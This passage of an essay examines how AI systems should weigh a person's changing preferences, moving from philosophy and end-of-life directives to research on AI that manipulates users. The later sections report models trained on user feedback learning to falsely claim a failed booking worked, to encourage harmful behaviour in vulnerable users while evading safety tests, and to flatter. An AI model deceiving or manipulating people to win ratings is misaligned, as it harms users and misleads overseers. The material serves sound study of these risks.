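That resolves the roller coaster case but not the heir's, and it doesn't show that a past ideal should take priority. Rønnow-Rasmussen's *Preference-utilitarianism and Past Preferences* describes Tom, who has inherited his parents' house and doesn't mind whether he sells it. His sister once strongly opposed selling, but now she would rather like to sell. If only the strength of a preference matters, Tom should keep the house, even though his sister no longer objects to selling and would be disappointed if he didn't. The same reasoning could even favor a world with nobody left in it, if it fulfilled enough of the wishes of the dead, over a world of living people who are getting what they want.

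Rønnow-Rasmussen finds it implausible that past preferences can't be satisfied at all. People want things to happen after they have died or changed, and those things can happen. Excluding a preference merely because it is past also seems arbitrary. Bostrom adds an objection from relativity, in which whether a distant person has already had a desire can depend on how fast the observer is moving. If past preferences didn't count, someone with a fast enough spaceship could escape an obligation by flying away. Bykvist argues in other work that preference utilitarians need not satisfy every outgrown wish, even if they don't exclude preferences merely for being past.

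### When each choice creates its own judge

Deferring to your future preferences can lead to bad choices, though people often do it when they tell themselves they'll be glad they did something. In Pettigrew's example, Deborah wants a baby but has a virus, and a child conceived now would very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, the risk is gone. She now much prefers to wait. But if she conceives now, she will probably love that child so much that she wouldn't exchange it for any other, including the healthy child she could have had. She would then be glad she hadn't waited, but that seems a terrible reason not to wait.

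If she waits, she will be glad of that too, so she will later prefer whichever choice she made. In other cases, a person will later prefer the option she turned down, whichever that was. *Prudence for Changing Selves* (Bykvist 2006) considers someone who knows that if she marries she will prefer being single, and that if she stays single she will prefer being married. A machine told to follow her later preferences can't advise her, because it would first have to know what she will choose.

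In Bykvist's solution, each possible self judges only the life it would lead. Suppose the selves rate the lives as follows, where a positive number means favoring a life, a negative number means disfavoring it, and zero means indifference.

| | Her rating of life 1 | Her rating of life 2 |
|---|---|---|
| If she leads life 1 | 0 | −2 |
| If she leads life 2 | 8 | 6 |

She would be indifferent to life 1 if she led it (0) and would favor life 2 if she led it (6). Bykvist compares only these two numbers, so life 2 is better for her. How the self in life 2 feels about life 1 is irrelevant, since that self never leads life 1.

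The obvious objection is that, in the same table, she would prefer life 1 whichever life she led, so a machine that steers her into life 2 overrules both of the people she might become. Bykvist accepts this because comparisons alone leave out how much she would like or hate the life she leads. Suppose she would rate both lives at −20 if she led life 1, and both at 20 if she led life 2. She would not prefer one life to the other in either case, yet she would hate leading the first and love leading the second. Comparisons can also run in a circle. With three possible lives, each self can have consistent preferences, and yet the selves who lead lives 1 and 2 can both prefer life 1 to life 2, those who lead lives 2 and 3 can both prefer life 2 to life 3, and those who lead lives 3 and 1 can both prefer life 3 to life 1.

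Bykvist's argument succeeds against anyone who looks only at comparisons. But to apply it, a machine must know how strongly one possible self favors her life compared with how strongly another favors hers, and, as Broome argued about taste and age, a person's choices don't reveal that. Bykvist replies that people often compare feelings across persons, for example when they say that Jane loves John more than Jake loves Kath. He also suggests measuring each rating from a point of indifference. That gives each self's scale a zero, but it doesn't establish whether a unit on one self's scale equals a unit on another's.

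A worse difficulty is that a drug would pass both the rule and Parfit's own test of gladness if it made the addict glad enough to be addicted. Bykvist acknowledges that his solution doesn't deal with the creation of new preferences or with conflicts between preferences held at different times in one life. McKerlie (2007), in *Comments on Krister Bykvist 'Prudence for Changing Selves'*, accepts the broadest form of the solution, on which prudence favors creating whichever self would be better off.

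### Pettigrew's weighted sum

Russell's *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* refers readers to Pettigrew for work on changing preferences. Pettigrew came to the subject through his own decision about whether to adopt a child. He had been unsure for over a decade, partly because he had watched friends become parents and come to value time with their child above time with friends. He might be better off childless by his present values but better off as a father by the values he would acquire.

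Pettigrew considers three ways to avoid the problem of changing values and thinks none of them works in general. The first is that values may never change at a deep enough level, so that Erik, who could pay £50 now for a theme-park trip at ninety, values enjoyment at every age. The second is that people may be able to rank the sets of values they might have and use that ranking to choose. The third is that there may be one correct set of values that everyone should apply. In *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, Pettigrew sums up his own view by saying that he should treat himself as a kind of corporation made up of selves with different values.

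The problem then resembles combining the opinions of a group. A project summary from the University of Bristol compares it to turning the judgments of many climate scientists into one forecast of sea level, where the most popular method is a weighted average. Pettigrew also gives a more direct argument for averaging. Suppose Ana at thirty gives walking a utility of 2 and sailing 8, and at sixty she gives walking 8 and sailing 2. On a graph, these are the points (2, 8) and (8, 2), and every weighted average lies on the line between them. If a machine uses (7, 7), that point is about 5.1 units from each self, while (5, 5) is only about 4.2 units from each. For any point off the line, some point on it is closer to both selves, so the machine should use a point on the line.

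This assumes that the two selves' utilities share a scale and that straight-line distance correctly measures their disagreement. Even if both assumptions hold, it doesn't determine which point on the line to choose. Pettigrew offers considerations for that choice instead of a formula. Past selves can have some weight, and they have a claim to it when the present self benefits from their sacrifices. His character Blandine spent years wanting to be a musician and now wants only to study physics. On this view, what she owes the would-be musician depends on what that earlier self gave up for her. For future selves, he builds on Parfit's idea that a person's ties to them can weaken, and considers giving more weight to those whose values are closer to the present self's.

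Such a weighting could affect Aneri's choice between conservation work and police work. Conservation suits her present values. Police work would teach her to value conformity, and it would then suit her slightly better than conservation suits her now. If conservation scores 10 for fit and police work scores 10.5, a plain comparison favors police work. If her more conformist self has 0.9 times the weight of a self like her present one, police work scores 9.45, which is less than conservation's 10.

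Weighting preferences by their closeness to the present can make people inconsistent, because the weights change as time passes. The philosopher Arif Ahmed objects that someone could exploit such people by offering them a series of trades that leaves them worse off. Pettigrew replies that being open to exploitation doesn't make a person irrational. That may be right about people, but a machine that handles someone's savings would need protection from such trades either way.

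The most serious objection to a weighted sum is that the result depends almost entirely on the weights. In the job example, A wins if Ana's early self has more than two sevenths of the weight, about 29 percent, and B wins if it has less. Somebody has to choose the figure. If Ana chooses it at age thirty, she can give nearly all the weight to her present self, and the machine is back to following her present preferences. If the machine's designers choose it, they decide how much of her life she may bind. A weighted sum usefully makes the disagreement precise, but it doesn't settle which self's preferences should prevail.

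### What Paul thinks nobody can know

In *Transformative Experience* (2014), L. A. Paul doubts that a person facing such a choice can even assign values to the outcomes. She argues that some experiences teach you something you could learn in no other way, and that some also change what you care about. Becoming a parent may do both. In one of her examples, you have a chance to become a vampire. All your friends who have done it say it is wonderful, but they can't explain it to you, and you suspect that they say so partly because they are now vampires.

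*L. A. Paul on transformative experience and decision theory II* (2014) sets out the rule Paul is challenging, which is to choose the act with the highest expected utility. Paul argues that if you don't know what being a parent would be like for you, you can't supply the utilities, so you can't use the rule. She suggests deciding instead by whether you want to discover who you would become.

Pettigrew replies that the unknown utility can be treated as one more uncertain fact about the world. Being unsure what you like is formally the same as being sure that you like likable things but unsure which things are likable. Suppose Ana thinks there is a 70 percent chance that she would value being a parent at 10 and a 30 percent chance that she would value it at −5. The expected value is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 5 = 5.5. If staying childless is worth 4, maximizing expected value favors having a child. Russell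 sides with Pettigrew and notes that Harsanyi used the same method in game theory in the 1960s.

Paul answers that someone who decides this way is relying on statistics about other parents, when she ought to choose from her own point of view. This worry is reasonable for Ana, but it has less force against a machine, which always has to judge her life from the outside and is designed to be unsure of her preferences. A machine can use Pettigrew's device to decide how to act when it doesn't know what Ana will value as a mother, but the device doesn't settle whether those future values should count. If she rates parenthood at −2 by her present values, the best choice depends on which values the machine uses.

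### Margo's directive

Russell raises the dilemma for medical patients whose minds are intact. Dementia is harder, because the later self can no longer reconsider what the earlier one decided. The standard case is Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease whom a medical student, Andrew Firlik, described in 1991. She turned the pages of mysteries without following them, painted the same picture again and again, loved peanut-butter-and-jelly sandwiches, and seemed to be one of the happiest people he had known. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin asked what doctors should do if, years earlier, she had signed a directive refusing treatment for any other life-threatening illness once she had dementia. For example, she might now have pneumonia that antibiotics would cure.

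In *Life's Dominion* (1993), Dworkin argued that Margo's directive should prevail. He distinguished experiential interests, such as comfort and enjoyment, from critical interests, which concern what makes a life good as a whole. Margo can no longer think about her critical interests, but on his view she still has them, much as an unconscious person can still have an interest in how others treat their reputation. He thought the point of autonomy is to let people shape their lives by their own values. Since Margo can no longer do this, he concluded that her last competent decision stands. Dworkin admitted that compassion might stop doctors from letting her die, but he thought treating her would violate her autonomy.

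Rebecca Dresser, a professor of law and medical ethics, replied in 1995. She pointed out that many people don't live by an overall plan and care more about how their days go. Those who sign directives often know little about dementia, and may imagine patients as miserable when they are content. Competent patients can change their minds when they learn more, but Margo no longer can. Dresser also questioned whether Margo is clearly the same person as the woman who signed, since the disease destroys much of the memory and character that connect them. She thought Margo's doctors should attend to the patient in front of them, who gains from being alive.

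Russell's definition of a preference as a ranking of whole futures fits Dworkin's critical interests well, and a machine built on it would lean toward following the directive. But the two-film test assumes that the viewer has seen both films. A woman who signs a directive at fifty has seen neither, and might have written something else if she had watched a year of Margo's afternoons. So even someone who accepts Dworkin's view of autonomy has to answer Dresser's point about information. Watching the film wouldn't persuade everyone to cancel their directives, because someone might see that she would be happy and still not want her life to end that way.

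### How often patients change their minds

Advance directives are more useful if people's wishes last. In *Stability of End-of-Life Preferences*, Auriemma, Nadiger and colleagues (2014) point out that policies promoting advance directives assume that wishes do last. Earlier reviews mostly supported this assumption, but many of the studies they covered asked patients about their wishes only twice, a short time apart.

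The newest evidence is less reassuring. *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025) reviews 25 studies of 5,711 seriously ill patients. The studies covered overall goals, such as comfort or a longer life, and preferences about particular treatments and the place of death. At least half of the patients changed their goals or preferences in 10 of the 25 studies (40 percent), and in the same proportion of the good-quality studies (6 of 15). In three randomized trials, helping patients plan their care between assessments did not significantly affect how often they changed their goals or preferences.

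These figures don't mean that 40 percent of patients changed their minds, and they depend heavily on how often researchers asked, because a patient counted as unstable after a single change. Suppose every patient has a 10 percent chance of changing their answer each time they are asked again. Then 10 percent will have changed at least once after two assessments, and 47 percent after seven. Murali and colleagues found that the share of patients who changed was about 7 percentage points higher for each extra assessment. They also used the highest estimate when a study gave several. But a few studies counted patients who dropped out as stable, which would hide some changes.

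Individual studies show how much the answer depends on the group and the question:

- In *The stability of treatment preferences among patients with advanced cancer*, 71 of 104 patients (68 percent) kept the same preference between life-prolonging and comfort care for up to three months, while 33 (32 percent) changed at least once, in no consistent direction. Only 44 patients remained in the study at three months.
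- *Stability over time in the preferences of older persons for life-sustaining treatment* (2013) followed 85 people aged 65 or over in Granada, Spain. After 18 months, 86 percent had not changed their preferences. Illness and the death of a relative made a difference, but age and sex didn't.
- *The stability of care preferences following acute illness* began with 82 frail older people. The importance they gave to extending life was stable in only 33 of 54 (61 percent), compared with at least 80 percent for each of five other aims, such as comfort and independence.

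Most research of this kind covers older white people living at home in North America or Europe, according to *Exploring older people's end-of-life care preferences over time*.

Many of the changes may not be preference changes in Russell's sense. Murali and colleagues found that shifts were often associated with patients' health, mood and understanding of their prognosis. A man who asks for aggressive treatment because he believes it will cure him may still rank whole futures as he did before, and a correct prognosis might bring back his old answer. Murali and colleagues also cite a study that asked terminally ill patients about their will to live every twelve hours and found that it rose and fell with their health and emotions. This is a reason to distrust any single answer, whether it was recorded in a directive or given at the bedside.

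### The machine at the bedside

Suppose Harriet wrote at forty that she would never accept a ventilator. At seventy she is seriously ill, her mind is clear, and she asks for one. Margo, who has pneumonia and a directive of her own, is in the next room.

| Rule | Harriet | Margo |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the present | Ventilate | Treat, if her contentment counts as a preference |
| Honor the past | Withhold | Withhold |
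| Defer to the future | Ventilate if she would be glad of it afterward | Treat if she would stay content |
| Let each self decide about its own time | Ventilate | Treat |
| Add up the selves | Depends on the weights | Depends on the weights |

Following Harriet's earlier instructions looks wrong, because she wrote them for a time when she might be unable to speak, and she can still speak. The machine should make sure that she understands her prognosis, ask again if there is time, and then do as she says. Most of the rules give this result, and Dworkin would agree with it because she can still run her own life.

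Deferring to later preferences has a hidden bias in both cases, because a patient will be alive to be glad or sorry about the machine's decision only if it treats her. A rule that counts only later preferences therefore counts only those of survivors. It can favor treatment even for a patient who has steadily refused it for years, as long as she would adapt afterward, and it gives no weight to people's reasons for refusing.

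Margo's case depends on how her preferences are weighted, and duration settles it less clearly than it did the case of the wall. Suppose she held the wish in her directive for twenty years at a strength of 3 a year, and would enjoy four more years of life at a strength of 10 a year. Weighting by years gives 60 for withholding antibiotics and 40 for treating her. But for most of those twenty years she wasn't thinking about dementia. Bostrom calls a desire held in this way latent, and observes that most desires are latent most of the time. The machine lets her die if latent desires count in full, but treats her if only conscious desires count, because she thought about the wish for only a few hours in total.

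The machine also can't ask her which to choose. It would have to [predict](#) what she would have said if she had seen both films, and then decide whether to serve that hypothetical woman or the one eating the sandwich.

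## Machines that change the preferences they serve

Illness changed what Harriet wanted, and dementia changed Margo. The machine at their bedsides only had to decide which of their preferences to follow. But a machine that talks to someone every day can itself change what that person wants. If its score depends on how satisfied the person is, it may score higher by changing their preferences than by serving them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote, Russell and colleagues, 2024) models this problem mathematically.

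### Adding a state of mind

Engineers often describe a machine's task as a Markov decision process. Its states are the situations that can arise, and its actions are what the machine can do in them. A transition rule sets the probability of each next state, given the current state and action. A reward function assigns a number to each step. A policy specifies which action to take in each state, and the best policy has the highest expected total reward over a set number of steps, called the horizon. For a machine that picks songs, the state might be the songs it has played so far, the action the next song, and the reward the listener's rating.

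Carroll and colleagues add a variable, θ, for the person's state of mind, and call the result a Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process. In the assistance game, θ stood for fixed preferences that the machine learned. Here θ can change, and the transition rule includes how each action affects it. Each value of θ has its own reward function, which rates all possible steps, including those taken while the person is in another state of mind. A sober man can therefore rate what a machine does for him when he is drunk.

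The variable θ covers beliefs and moods as well as preferences, so some changes in it are not preference changes in Russell's sense. Carroll and colleagues accept this because current methods for learning rewards from people can't reliably separate the three.

A process is normatively ambiguous if no policy is best according to every state of mind the person could reach. If one policy is best according to all of them, the machine can follow it. Otherwise, somebody has to decide which states of mind should count in rating the policies.

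In the model, a machine's policy influences a person if it changes the course their state of mind would take if the machine did nothing, or the probabilities of different courses. An objective creates an influence incentive if every policy that is best under it influences the person. The definition includes side effects, so a machine can have an influence incentive even if nothing in its training targeted the person's preferences.

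### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Bob dislikes conspiracy theories. At each step, a machine can show him some or do nothing. Showing him some makes him a conspiracy theorist by the next step, and doing nothing returns him to his original state of mind. By his original preferences, each step of doing nothing is worth 10 and each step of showing him conspiracy theories is worth −100, even if he is a conspiracy theorist at the time. By his altered preferences, showing him conspiracy theories is worth 100 and doing nothing is worth −100.

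Suppose the machine adds up Bob's satisfaction as he feels it at each moment. The original Bob rates the first exposure −100, but the converted Bob rates all the later ones.

| Horizon | Do nothing throughout | Expose Bob at every step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 10 | −100 |
| 2 steps | 20 | −100 + 100 = 0 |
| 3 steps | 30 | −100 + 200 = 100 |
| 10 steps | 100 | −100 + 900 = 800 |

If the machine plans over three or more steps, it converts Bob. The original Bob would rate three steps of exposure at −300, while the converted Bob would rate them at +300, so it is unclear whether the machine should convert him.

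One might object that −100 is too mild, because if Bob is horrified by the prospect of life as a conspiracy theorist, his first rating should reflect all the years he stands to lose. Carroll and colleagues answer that the converted Bob could then raise his own ratings to stay converted, and the original Bob could respond again, without end. They also point out that the sum assumes the two Bobs' ratings are on the same scale, the assumption Broome attacked.

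In another of their examples, a machine that maximizes the sum of a person's ratings acts against the wishes of both selves. In one state of mind, the person rates doing nothing at 5 and influence at 0. In the other, the ratings are 25 and 20. Both selves want the machine to do nothing at every step. Over two steps, doing nothing earns 5 + 5 = 10, but influencing the person into the second state and then doing nothing earns 0 + 25 = 25, so the machine influences the person. The second pair of ratings is just the first pair plus 20, so both selves have exactly the same preferences. The extra 20 may mean that the person is happier in the second state, in which case the machine has arguably done some good, or it may mean only that people in that state give higher ratings.

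### Why patience makes influence pay

Carroll and colleagues prove a theorem for a simple class of cases in which the person has two possible states of mind, the effects of every action are certain, and a change from the first state to the second is permanent. If the machine can get a higher long-run average reward per step after changing the person, by the new ratings, than it can by never changing them, by the original ratings, then over a long enough horizon every policy that maximizes felt satisfaction changes the person.

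The proof works because the change causes a loss only once but a gain at every later step. If Bob's conversion were permanent, the gain would be 100 − 10 = 90 per step. Even if he rated the first exposure at −10,000, converting him would yield a higher total by the 113th step, or in less than four months if the machine sent him one message a day.

A short planning horizon removes some bad incentives, but it also makes a machine ignore later harms. A machine that looks only one step ahead has no reason to accept −100 now for later gains. It also has no reason to avoid a misleading headline that gets a click today and leaves the reader disillusioned with the site tomorrow. Carroll and colleagues note that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. Longer horizons could also let a system discover how to make its users addicted.

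It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system looks. Suppose a video site picks each video to maximize the user's predicted viewing time over the whole session, and repeatedly retrains on the results. Each choice looks shortsighted, but under mild assumptions the system ends up with the same policy as one that plans ahead.

### Eight objectives

Real-time reward is the sum of felt satisfaction, which is roughly what a recommender system maximizes when engineers train it on clicks. Carroll and colleagues compare it with seven alternatives. Besides Bob, one of their test cases is Derek, adapted from Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He is doing nothing about it, although his AI assistant could motivate him. If he did become a poet, he would hate the life.

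Initial reward rates every step by the preferences the person had at the start. It protects Bob if he starts out disliking conspiracy theories. If he starts as a believer, the machine keeps him one and converts him back if he drifts away. The machine pushes Derek into poetry and keeps him there, because that is what he wanted at first. As a poet, he rates each step at −10. If the ambitious Derek rated each of those steps at +10, the machine would record a total of about +300 after thirty steps, while Derek's ratings as a poet would total about −300. The machine ignores later preferences when it rates a step, but it still changes them as a by-product of serving the earlier ones.

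Carroll and colleagues count Derek's fate as a bad result but allow that readers may disagree. A reader who accepts Russell's two-film test has grounds to disagree. If Derek watched the film of his unhappy life as a poet and still chose it, then the push led him to the life he prefers when he compares whole lives.

Final reward rates the whole course of events by the preferences the person ends up with. People often do understand things better afterward, but this objective leaves the machine free to change their preferences to get a higher rating. Even with a horizon of one step, the machine converts Bob, because the converted Bob rates the exposure at 100, while an unconverted Bob would have rated doing nothing at 10. In Derek's case, the best policy motivates him at every step except the last, so that the ambitious Derek is back when the rating is made. Carroll and colleagues think reinforcement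 learning from human feedback resembles this objective, because annotators judge a response after reading it, so a response that flatters them can raise the rating they give it.

Natural-shift reward rates each step by the preferences the person would have had at that time if the machine had done nothing. This lets people's tastes develop, but the machine can't help anyone develop further than they would have alone. It also fails Derek, because he would have stayed ambitious without the machine, so the machine pushes him into poetry.

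A stricter version, constrained real-time reward, adds up the satisfaction a person feels but forbids every policy that alters the natural course of their state of mind. This protects both men, but it would also stop a tutor from sparking a student's interest in chemistry. In most of the paper's examples, its only optimal policy is to do nothing.

With myopic reward, the machine maximizes reward only one step ahead. It doesn't push the original Bob toward conspiracy theories, but it keeps feeding them to a Bob who already believes them, and it still produces clickbait. With privileged reward, the designer chooses one state of mind whose preferences the machine should serve, such as the one the person would have if fully informed. This works if the designer chooses the right one, but the objective doesn't help find it. Choosing the ambitious Derek, for example, produces the unhappy poet.

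The last objective applies the Pareto condition to a person's possible selves. A policy is acceptable only if every self the person could become rates it at least as highly as doing nothing. Among the acceptable policies, the machine picks one for which no alternative is better for one self without being worse for another. Suppose Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and the machine could encourage either. The cook and the teacher would each prefer their own career, but every possible Taylor thinks staying stuck is the worst outcome, so the machine may encourage either choice.

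Such agreement is rare. Under the rule, every self a person could become has a veto over anything except inaction, even selves who could exist only because the machine had manipulated the person. The more ways a machine can change someone, the less it may do to help. The rule also requires a clear definition of inaction, which is hard to give for a news feed because it has to show something. In the clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treat showing ordinary news as inaction and admit that this is somewhat arbitrary.

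The table matches the objectives to the rules for choosing between a person's selves. It assumes that Bob starts out disliking conspiracy theories and, for every objective except myopic reward, that the horizon is at least three steps.

| Objective | Closest rule for selves | Bob | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Add up the selves, weighted by time | Converts him | Leaves him alone |
| Final | Defer to the future | Converts him | Pushes him until the last step |
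| Initial | Follow the present at the start, then honor the past | Leaves him alone | Pushes him |
| Natural-shift | Add up the selves he would have had without the machine | Leaves him alone | Pushes him |
| Constrained real-time | Add up the selves, with influence forbidden | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |
| Myopic | Let each self decide about its own time | Leaves him alone | Pushes him |
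| Privileged | None of the five; one set of values is correct | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice |
| Pareto | None of the five; all possible selves must agree | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |

Only the constrained objective and the Pareto rule are sure to leave both men alone, because they recommend inaction. Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious to be very useful.

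### The same numbers with a different story

The drawback of caution is clearer in the case of Diana, who is lying on the couch, tired and scrolling through bad news. An AI personal trainer can either nudge her to work out or do nothing. While tired, she rates doing nothing at 10 and a nudge at −100. Once a nudge has energized her, she rates further nudges at 100 and doing nothing at −100. Bob's case has exactly the same numbers, yet many people who think the machine should leave Bob alone would let it nudge Diana.

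If they are right, an objective based only on the numbers has to treat both cases alike, so it cannot get both right. The difference must lie in something not captured by the numbers, such as how the change comes about. Bob's conversion presumably works by giving him false beliefs, while exercise doesn't deceive Diana. A better model might represent beliefs separately, but its designers would still have to judge which changes are acceptable.

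The model also assumes, unrealistically, that the machine knows every state of mind a person could reach, how that person would rate each step while in it, and what each action does to the person. The ambiguity remains even with all this knowledge, so collecting more data about people won't remove it. The model's reward functions also can't rate a change of mind directly. Bob can give low ratings to the machine's actions, but he can't say that he would accept the same conversion if it came from reading on his own.

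Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help friends whose preferences change without a general theory of how to do it. That is encouraging for everyday assistance, but the comparison may not hold for a machine whose policy has been optimized against a million people's ratings, since a friend's behavior usually hasn't been.

### Training on simulated users

In the model, a machine finds the best policy by calculation. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) used simulated users to test whether a language model would find such a policy by chance in training. They began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and rated each response positive or negative. The researchers trained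 Llama on those ratings, collected new conversations and repeated the process.

They used four kinds of conversation, with 128,000 different starting points in all. When every simulated user rewarded bad behavior, the model learned it within a few rounds:

- Users who wanted to take drugs or commit violence asked a chatbot therapist for support, and the model learned to encourage them.
- Users asked for help with a booking, but the booking tool failed. The model learned to say that it had worked.
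- Users wondered whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, because users who went ahead had a good time at first and rated the rest of the conversation highly.
- Users asked political questions, and the model learned to agree strongly with even the most extreme views.

Most real people would not reward a therapist for encouraging a drug habit, so the researchers repeated the therapy experiment with only 2 percent of users rewarding that behavior. The model learned to recognize these users from their background descriptions, even when the descriptions didn't label them as gullible. It encouraged their harmful behavior while giving everyone else sensible advice.

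Two safeguards helped only in part. Mixing in standard safety training had little effect on the therapy conversations, even when it made up 75 percent of the data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking conversations, this filtering stopped the lies, but the model then learned to talk users out of traveling, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often failed to detect these behaviors. In the version with 2 percent vulnerable users, the trained model scored the same as the original.

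The experiment, which involved no real people, shows that ordinary training can find and exploit an influence incentive, even with a weak optimizer and a horizon of one or two turns. It is weaker evidence about preference change. The therapy model exploited desires its users already had, and the booking model deceived users about a fact. Only the conversations about trying something harmful come close to Bob's case, because the model changed what users did, which changed how they rated it. Williams and colleagues also tried horizons of up to ten turns, where the theorem predicts more influence, but training became unstable and harmful behavior didn't increase much.

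### Evidence from real people

Experiments with real participants support one part of this account, that people reward some influence that doesn't serve them well. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people discussed personal conflicts with an AI model that either flattered them or didn't. Those who got the flattering model were less willing to repair the conflict afterward, but they trusted the model more, rated its answers higher and said they were more likely to come back. The flattering model mentioned the other person less often, which may be why people were less willing to make up. A company that trained its model on these ratings would, intentionally or not, be training it to make people less conciliatory.

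*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of actual use, covers 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. A language model searched for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. The most common severe risk, distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. At a hundred million conversations a day, that would be 76,000 conversations with this risk daily. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1 percent of those about software.

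Sharma and colleagues found signs that users had actually adopted distorted beliefs in 0.048 percent of conversations, and that they had acted against their own values in 0.018 percent. For example, some users sent a message Claude had drafted and then said "it wasn't me". The researchers found no case in which a user's value judgments had demonstrably become distorted.

That last result is less reassuring than it sounds, because the method depends on users saying something revealing, such as that they regret what they did. Someone whose values have changed completely, like the converted Bob, is delighted and has no regret to express. Most of the users who had adopted distorted beliefs went on believing them. Counting regrets works best for detecting influence that partly failed, so these figures are probably too low, as Sharma and colleagues say.

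They also examined conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of distortion got more thumbs-up than average, a pattern Williams and colleagues had built into their simulated users. These conversations became more common over the year, but the cause is unclear because the kind of people who leave ratings may also have changed.

Controlled experiments can measure changes in values more directly, but their results differ on how long the changes last. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) randomly assigned people to short conversations, some with a chatbot instructed to persuade them. That chatbot shifted their moral judgments in the intended direction, the shift persisted, and most participants seemed unaware of it. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), people who used any of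 three AI systems for help with a judgment gave more priority to personal concerns, although nobody had mentioned values. That shift was strongest right after the conversation and had faded by the next task. The effects of deliberate persuasion may last longer than unintended ones. Even a temporary shift matters if a machine learns what people want by talking to them, because the machine would measure their values just when the conversation has moved them.

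People may also mistake such a change for self-discovery. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) found that chatbots could shift people's attitudes by framing policy questions in terms of particular values, though this tended to backfire with users who held different values. The study warns that users may mistake the chatbot's arguments for their own clarified views. A machine that asked them about their views would then record a preference change as a preference update.

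None of these experiments shows what people's preferences would have become without AI, the comparison the model requires. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) describes the closest equivalent, a randomized study in which people gave up Facebook before the 2018 US elections. They followed the news less, became less polarized and reported greater well-being. This gives a rough estimate of how people would change without one platform for a few weeks. Nobody can run the same experiment over a lifetime, or on a technology that everyone around the participants is still using.

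### If the variable were who exists

Carroll and colleagues suggest that their model could also describe a society whose combined preferences change. They don't apply it to births, but one can extend it by letting θ stand for who exists and what those people want. The machine's actions then change the population, just as they changed Bob.

Suppose the valley's community would have a total satisfaction of 100 a year without the reservoir. Building the dam lowers the present community's total by 500 in the first year. After that, a different community forms around the water, with a total of 120 a year. If the machine adds up satisfaction as people feel it, the cumulative total is higher with the dam from the 27th year. The theorem's proof doesn't require θ to describe a single person, so a patient enough machine will replace one population with another whenever the second has a higher long-run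 average. It makes no difference whether the extra 20 comes from happier people, more people or people who are easier to please. The calculation does need a common scale with a zero point, which these people's choices don't provide.

Of the other objectives, initial reward becomes the indirect view of future people. Final reward lets the last inhabitants judge everything that came before, and they may well approve of whatever led to their existence. Natural-shift reward counts the people who would have lived there if the machine had done nothing, even if the machine's advice means they are never born, and ignores the people born instead.

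Constrained real-time reward only made the machine cautious with Bob, but it becomes almost impossible to satisfy when future people are considered. A machine can book a hotel for Bob without changing his outlook on life, but almost any large decision, such as building a dam or a road or setting a tax, affects who is born.

The Pareto rule has a different problem when the machine's choice affects who will exist. The original Bob and the converted Bob can both compare being left alone with being converted, because Bob exists either way. But a girl who will be born only if the government builds the dam can't say whether she would prefer a valley in which she was never born. If the machine treats her as having no objection, the rule lets it create any future person as long as the living agree, but if it requires her consent, it can never recommend the dam.

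## How a machine could learn what absent people want

The girl who will be born only if the government builds the dam can't consent to it or show a machine what she would like. Under Russell's third principle, behavior is the ultimate source of evidence about preferences, and neither she nor Ana at sixty has done anything yet. Past selves are easier to learn about because they leave behind letters, purchases and signed directives, though nobody can ask them what they meant.

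Russell ties preferences to the choices people would make as well as those they do make, so it makes sense to ask what an absent person would prefer. But the machine has to infer the answer from some substitute for behavior, such as people's forecasts about themselves, relatives' guesses, models built from a person's records, or living people who speak for future generations.

### Asking people about their own future

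The simplest substitute for Ana's later behavior is her own prediction, but people seem to underestimate how much they will change. In *The End of History Illusion*, Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013) studied more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68, mostly recruited through the website of a popular television show. Some predicted how they would change over the next ten years, and others reported how they had changed over the last ten. The researchers compared predictions and reports about the same decade of life, such as 18-year-olds' predictions with 28-year-olds' recollections. At every age, people looking back reported more change than people looking ahead expected.

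In the first study, 7,519 people rated their personalities. On a scale where 1 means no change, the agreement between present and predicted ratings was 0.65, and between present and remembered ratings 0.51. People might have remembered more change than had occurred, so the researchers checked a separate American survey that had measured 3,808 adults twice, about ten years apart. The agreement between those two measurements was 0.52, almost the same as the 0.51 for remembered ratings. Predicted changes were also smaller than remembered ones for basic values, and for favorites such as music, food and hobbies.

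A smaller study of 170 people measured the error in dollars. Some named their favorite band and said they would pay an average of $129 now to see it in ten years. Others named their favorite band from ten years earlier and said they would pay an average of $80 to see it next week. The long wait and the risk that the band would break up should have made the first ticket cheaper. This result is the closest to Russell's problem, because the first group was deciding how much to spend on behalf of a later self.

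In *"The end of history illusion" illusion* (2013), Jarrett objected that the study relied on memories instead of following people over time. The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg found a subtler flaw, which *Reflecting on the end of history illusion illusion* (2013) illustrates. Suppose someone scores 50 for extraversion and expects to move 15 points over the decade, but doesn't know in which direction. Her best single prediction is 50, halfway between 35 and 65, so she appears to expect no change. The questions about favorites have a similar problem. If each of five favorites has a 40 percent chance of changing, "the same" is the best answer to every question, even though two of the five will change on average.

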